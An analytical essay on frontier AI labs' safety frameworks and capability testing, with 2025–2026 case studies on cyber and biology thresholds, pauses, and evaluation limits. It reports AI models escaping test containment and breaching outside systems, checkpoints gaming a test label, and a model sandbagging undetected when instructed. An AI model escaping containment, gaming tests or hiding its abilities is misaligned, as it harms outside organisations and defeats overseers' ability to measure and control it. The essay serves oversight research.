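In October 2024 Anthropic extended its time limit from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. According to the change log in its 2025 policy, testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also concluded that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how large the margin should be.

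Anthropic's revised rules required full testing of a model if a quick preliminary assessment found that its results on automated tests in risky fields showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully tested model, or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment and reach a decision within about a month. It then had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the dangerous level. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having reached that level.

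A longer interval between tests normally requires a larger margin. Anthropic lengthened the interval and removed the fixed margin in the same revision, which by itself makes a late warning more likely.

Testing every six months instead of every three could still be worthwhile if the extra time went into better elicitation. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, seeing all of a model's ability instead of half would slightly more than make up for the longer gap. Requiring a positive case for safety also rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. But Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether the case was good enough, and a written argument is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed number.

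The revision was also less explicit about testing during a run. The 2023 rule had applied to a fourfold increase "including if this occurs mid-training". The corresponding rule in the 2025 version covered new and existing models but didn't mention unfinished ones. Anthropic still planned to track effective compute during pretraining. It also promised that if an existing model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would compare any new model with that one during pretraining and pause the run once the new model was equally capable.

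OpenAI moved further from a fixed schedule. The main text of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer contains the twofold rule. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the state of the art even if only staff use them, and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing during development only if its forecasts and accounts of possible harm suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

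Under this rule, OpenAI will test for a dangerous ability during training if it foresees that ability. The rule may not lead to a mid-run test for unexpected abilities, which were the reason for the 2023 proposal. OpenAI did keep a strict response for the highest risk level, "critical" capability. It would halt further development of a model that reached that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

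OpenAI also divided its tests into two kinds, automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Every covered model gets the automated tests before release. Each automated test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can order a deep dive, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI said it needed tests that could keep up because training models to reason allowed it to release better models more often.

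Anthropic's preliminary and full assessments follow much the same pattern, and so does the Frontier Model Forum's advice to track easily measured indicators throughout a training run. The weakness of all three approaches is that nobody will order the full test if the initial ones miss a dangerous skill.

Google has also revised its rules, with new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. All three are organised around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) still required tests of how close a model was to those levels.

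The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers assessment before release. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" during development. That wording permits tests during training but doesn't commit OpenAI to any.

### Risk Reports instead of a testing schedule

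Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no fixed test interval, in either months or effective compute, but it requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers Anthropic considered, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify that risk.

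A Risk Report covers all the models that Anthropic has released and some that only its own staff use. Between reports, two events require a separate analysis:

- **Public release:** Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.
- **Internal use:** Anthropic determines that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It then has 30 days to publish its analysis.

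Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, loosened the timetable. Each report now describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report published on 31 July describes the situation on 1 July, and Anthropic's staff begin using a new model on 2 July. If the next report comes six months later, it could be the first to cover that model, almost seven months after its first use. The 30-day rule would bring the analysis forward only if Anthropic decided that the model was significantly riskier than earlier ones. The 30 days run from that decision, for which the policy sets no deadline.

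The rules for internal models also became narrower. In version 3.0, the relevant risks included help with chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, an internal model requires its own analysis only for risks from misaligned AI or automated research. The change makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, who can't use an internal model, but it doesn't address theft, which was one of the main reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for testing models before release.

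The most important change for early warning is what triggers an assessment. In 2023, the trigger was growth in a model's effective compute, which could happen in the middle of a training run. Now assessments are triggered by a set schedule or by customers or staff using a model. A checkpoint that nobody has started using doesn't trigger an assessment, however capable it is. Anthropic may still test its checkpoints and can include the results in a Risk Report, but the policy doesn't specify when it must test them.

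The reporting rules make it easier for outsiders to criticise Anthropic's decisions, though often only after staff or customers have begun using the model. Anthropic has to publish its overall reasoning and acknowledge gaps between its safeguards and what it recommends for the whole industry. Outside experts must review any report on a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research if the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

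### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0 replaced this with promises that depend on other companies. Anthropic now commits itself to delaying development in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

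- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

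Neither promise would require a delay for dangerous ability in biology alone. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know whether one of these situations applies. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

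Another of the company's reasons was that governments had acted slowly and that very capable models might need some protections that no single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The new policy adds that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

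Anthropic's later revisions support its point about ambiguity. In February 2026 the company defined its threshold for automated AI research as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July it had rewritten the definition twice. One way to meet the new threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the company can confirm that the threshold has been met only after seeing faster progress, the threshold will give little early warning.

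There is a reasonable case for the new policy. A promise that a company can't keep is of little use. Anthropic said openly that it could not meet some of its future safety standards alone, when it could have kept the old promise on paper by defining those standards so loosely that it would always meet them. The old promise also had exceptions. From the start, it allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. By 2025 Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI had a similar exception, provided its safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's.

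A promise to pause matters most when competitors are unlikely to pause, and Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. It also gave up the promise before the situation it feared had happened, writing in its new policy that the problem of one company pausing while others continue "has not yet arisen". The old rules could still work when it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that its models had reached the threshold for biological weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and it later described their cost as reasonable. In such cases, a company can also act earlier, though this means accepting more false alarms.

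There is little evidence about how competitors would respond if one company paused a training run, so it is unclear whether a pause would make the world safer. A company can still stop a run without a binding agreement with its rivals, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its framework at the time.

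Competition is a much weaker reason for dropping the testing schedule. A company can test its checkpoints at fixed intervals whatever its competitors do, and training can continue while it tests a copy. Ambiguous thresholds make the results harder to interpret, but a company can still promise to collect them on time.

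## Cases from 2025 and 2026: when warnings came and what followed

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported test results in 2025 or 2026 that reached, or might have reached, their own warning lines. Most of the results concerned cyberattacks or biology, and nearly all came from models at or near the end of training. In one case, warning signs that appeared during training were not acted on, and this led to a break-in at another company weeks later, in July 2026.

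### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step practice attack. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had not specifically trained the model to break into systems, and that the skill had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Shevlane and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that developers could accidentally produce models skilled at attacking systems, and Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far.

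An ability that nobody trained for may still be foreseeable. Scores on AISI's attack had been rising for a year and a half. Anyone following them could have expected some model to finish the attack before long, but had no good reason to expect it from the next one.

Anthropic responded by first giving access only to selected organisations. In June it released a safer version, which one of its product managers described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". The tests came in time for Anthropic to control the release, which matters most for preventing misuse by ordinary customers. But they gave no warning that would have helped against theft, because the finished weights already contained the skill.

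### Ignored signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model at the time. OpenAI never meant to release this model, so a rule requiring tests only before public release would not have covered it.

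OpenAI was training several research models in May and June. In late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, one of its teams noticed a model reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a second warning on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It repaired the affected system and resumed testing, because the people leading the response didn't understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own models.

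These signs concerned the models' tendencies rather than the abilities a capability test measures, but they still bear on the last premise of the 2023 argument, that developers will act on what they learn. OpenAI had weeks to act, but the information stayed with people who either couldn't stop the work or saw no need to. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have.

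On 27 June, OpenAI's default was to continue the activity. OpenAI now expects staff to pause it after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The tests themselves created much of the danger. To learn the full extent of a model's abilities, testers have to switch off some of its safeguards, and OpenAI had done so here. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The difficulty of the test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and much of the misbehaviour came from models stuck on those tasks. Testers need such tasks because a test that models can complete doesn't show the limits of their ability.

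Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. One case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

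These cases are far more serious than the deceptive messages sent during the GPT-4 evaluation, and they complicate the proposal to test checkpoints often. A developer has to secure the test environment against an ability before knowing whether the model has it, and each extra round of testing is another chance for containment to fail.

### What the tests of Astra showed

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after tracing the breach to its own models, OpenAI issued a formal warning about a different model, Astra. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan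 and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High".

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row comes from AISI and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how compiled programs function (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
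| Long attack scenarios (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 15% | 38% |
| Breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| AISI's hardest practice network | No successes | Success in every completed run |

The first three rows show a large improvement on tasks that the older model could sometimes do, while the last row seems to show a new ability. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because a run on the practice network counts as a success only if the whole attack works. The change would look abrupt to someone who saw only AISI's result, but the success rate on the attack scenarios roughly doubled.

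Astra's results in biology were mixed, so this leap was not general. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, recorded its highest score yet on a virology test. But Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on a third test. On one of OpenAI's tests of biological design, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.528 and 0.529. A forecast based on Astra's average improvement would have underestimated its gains in cyberattack and overestimated them in biology.

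### How late the warning came

OpenAI didn't say in its announcements how much of Astra's training remained on 7 August, but the model was already undergoing reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training met its new security requirements while many other workloads remained paused. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. The warning therefore came near the end of training, when OpenAI could still change the safeguards and the release but had already spent most of the model's cost.

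Astra had probably also reached the dangerous level by the time the August tests detected the danger. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It based this firmer judgement on additional evidence and evaluations, and didn't suggest that the model had become more capable since the August tests.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. In February 2026 it had released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level just below Critical. That gave it about six months' notice that a Critical model might be coming. Six months should be enough to prepare secure training systems, but OpenAI was not ready when the dangerous ability followed. In mid-August it was still moving workloads to systems that met its new standard.

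The August result was an early warning for the models that came after Astra. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher safety and security standards for them. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

The best-known response was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The pause seems to have had more to do with the Hugging Face breach than with Astra's test results. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that the pause followed the breach and was meant to strengthen the company's training systems. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". If the pause began when the company traced the breach to its own models on 20 July, it ended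 before the Astra results came in.

OpenAI has also given a broader explanation, saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to the same article, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Judging by the available dates, an accident probably did more than any capability test to cause the pause.

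In response to the Astra warning, OpenAI stopped any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, encrypted its checkpoints, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including by its own staff. The company estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the models being monitored. It also delayed Astra's release and, when the model came out, limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

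OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt further development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards were in place. Some work on Astra continued throughout, under the new controls. OpenAI kept this promise only if those controls were adequate, and the company itself judged whether they were. A complete halt would have been easier for outsiders to verify, but it would have stopped the safety research that OpenAI was moving to the secure systems first.

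The released model's safeguards are substantial but incomplete. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, a user who made eight would have about an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch such users, including separate programs that screen conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

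Competitors did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic, which in February had given up its unilateral promise to pause, said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety organisation Fathom, expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts last. OpenAI could manage a pause of a few weeks in part of its work, but this is weak evidence that a company would stop for six months while its rivals continued.

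### Whether the Critical rating was right

Outside evidence for the rating was mixed at first. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, found a sharp rise in ability but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels were a poor predictor of model success.

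Astra got further in tests by OpenAI's own experts than it had in Irregular's. The experts gave it a goal and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra found a way to take control of a widely used web browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting and let it direct up to 64 copies of itself, which may explain part of the difference from Irregular's results.

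AISI's tests removed much of the remaining doubt. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

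The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But these conditions also applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can't easily explain the difference between the models.

AISI published its results on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had waited for this kind of confirmation before applying its strictest safeguards, customers would have used the model without those safeguards all autumn. This is the main argument for requiring a company to act when it can't rule out a danger. Such a rule has a drawback when the danger turns out not to exist, as the cases in biology show.

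### Biology: false alarms or reasonable margins

Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The safeguards included tighter protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to block dangerous answers. OpenAI announced additional precautions the following month, as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

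Google's framework sets alert thresholds a safety margin below the dangerous level. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released both models. An alert is meant to prompt closer testing and preparation, so it isn't a mistake just because the model turns out to be below the dangerous level.

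The best direct evidence on whether such precautions were necessary came later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Mid-2025 AI models scored well on written biology tests, but their help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

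That result suggests that the models of 2025 were less dangerous than they might have been, but a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. If half the participants had help from a model and 10% of the others completed the tasks, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if about 27% of the helped group succeeded. The participants were also novices, and trained biologists might gain more or less from the same models. By the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released stronger models.

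A warning should count as a false alarm if the response was more burdensome than the risk justified, given what the company knew at the time. By that standard, the precautions of 2025 look like reasonable safety margins. The companies kept training and selling their models. They can also easily relax filters if later evidence is reassuring, but they cannot recall stolen weights. The same evidence would have been much too weak to justify abandoning a large training run.

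However, a precaution can become permanent if better evidence never comes. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, more than a year after it prepared for that level. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning line on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may no longer distinguish between strong models. On one of them, a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63% right, below the warning line of 80%. It crossed the line only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%.

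That method is cautious, but it means safety training can make a model look more dangerous in test results. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's large gains on some of these tests to more frequent refusals rather than greater ability. It adds that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

### Tests that models outgrow

The cases in both fields depend on tests that soon stop being informative. For Astra, OpenAI retired the two automated tests it had used to identify High cyber capability, because models now score near the maximum. Astra then scored 100% on one of the replacements, even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws from its training text, so it built another version from 20 flaws disclosed too recently to be in that text. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version.

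A biology test failed in a different way. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one would. Some intermediate checkpoints inferred this from a label in the test software that included the words "single true". OpenAI found the flaw by reading the models' records. A company that looked only at scores could have mistaken the checkpoints' use of this clue for progress in biology. The final version of Astra scored zero on the same test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%, and OpenAI is retiring the test.

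Replacing a test takes time. AISI spent five months building the network that both Astra models solved on first use, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to last much longer. METR's time horizons are growing about 2.6-fold every five months. A new test therefore has to be far too hard for the best models when work on it begins, or it will be out of date when it is ready.

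Kinniment and colleagues report the same difficulty with measuring models' ability to do AI research. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, so the comparison no longer shows how far ahead the models are. METR's newest time horizons come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models are also improving on tasks that are harder to score, but the testers' judgement affects those results. An evaluator can still tell that models are improving without being able to say how close they are to a particular threshold.

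METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and it published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A warning threshold gives the company little time to respond if well-informed experts still can't agree by then on whether a model has crossed it.

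In another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

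Their review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The company removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outside readers would conclude from the published evidence.

If limited capability is the main reason to think a model safe, the case for safety weakens as models become more capable, and it depends heavily on the tests that measure capability. Those tests could mislead if a model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when researchers instructed it to. The experiment did not show that Astra would do so unprompted, and OpenAI's tests found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions.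 But a company can no longer assume that it would notice deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests for the threshold would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Cybersecurity results give his doubt some support, since one OpenAI model failed every attempt on AISI's hardest network and the next major one succeeded every time.

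OpenAI's newest biology tests may do somewhat better, because their graded scores let a developer see successive models approach a warning line. In one test, models predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, and OpenAI compares the predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements. Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30, while the provisional warning line is 0.60. OpenAI set that line after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but says choosing one is difficult. No model has yet shown the dangerous ability, so nobody knows at what score it would appear.
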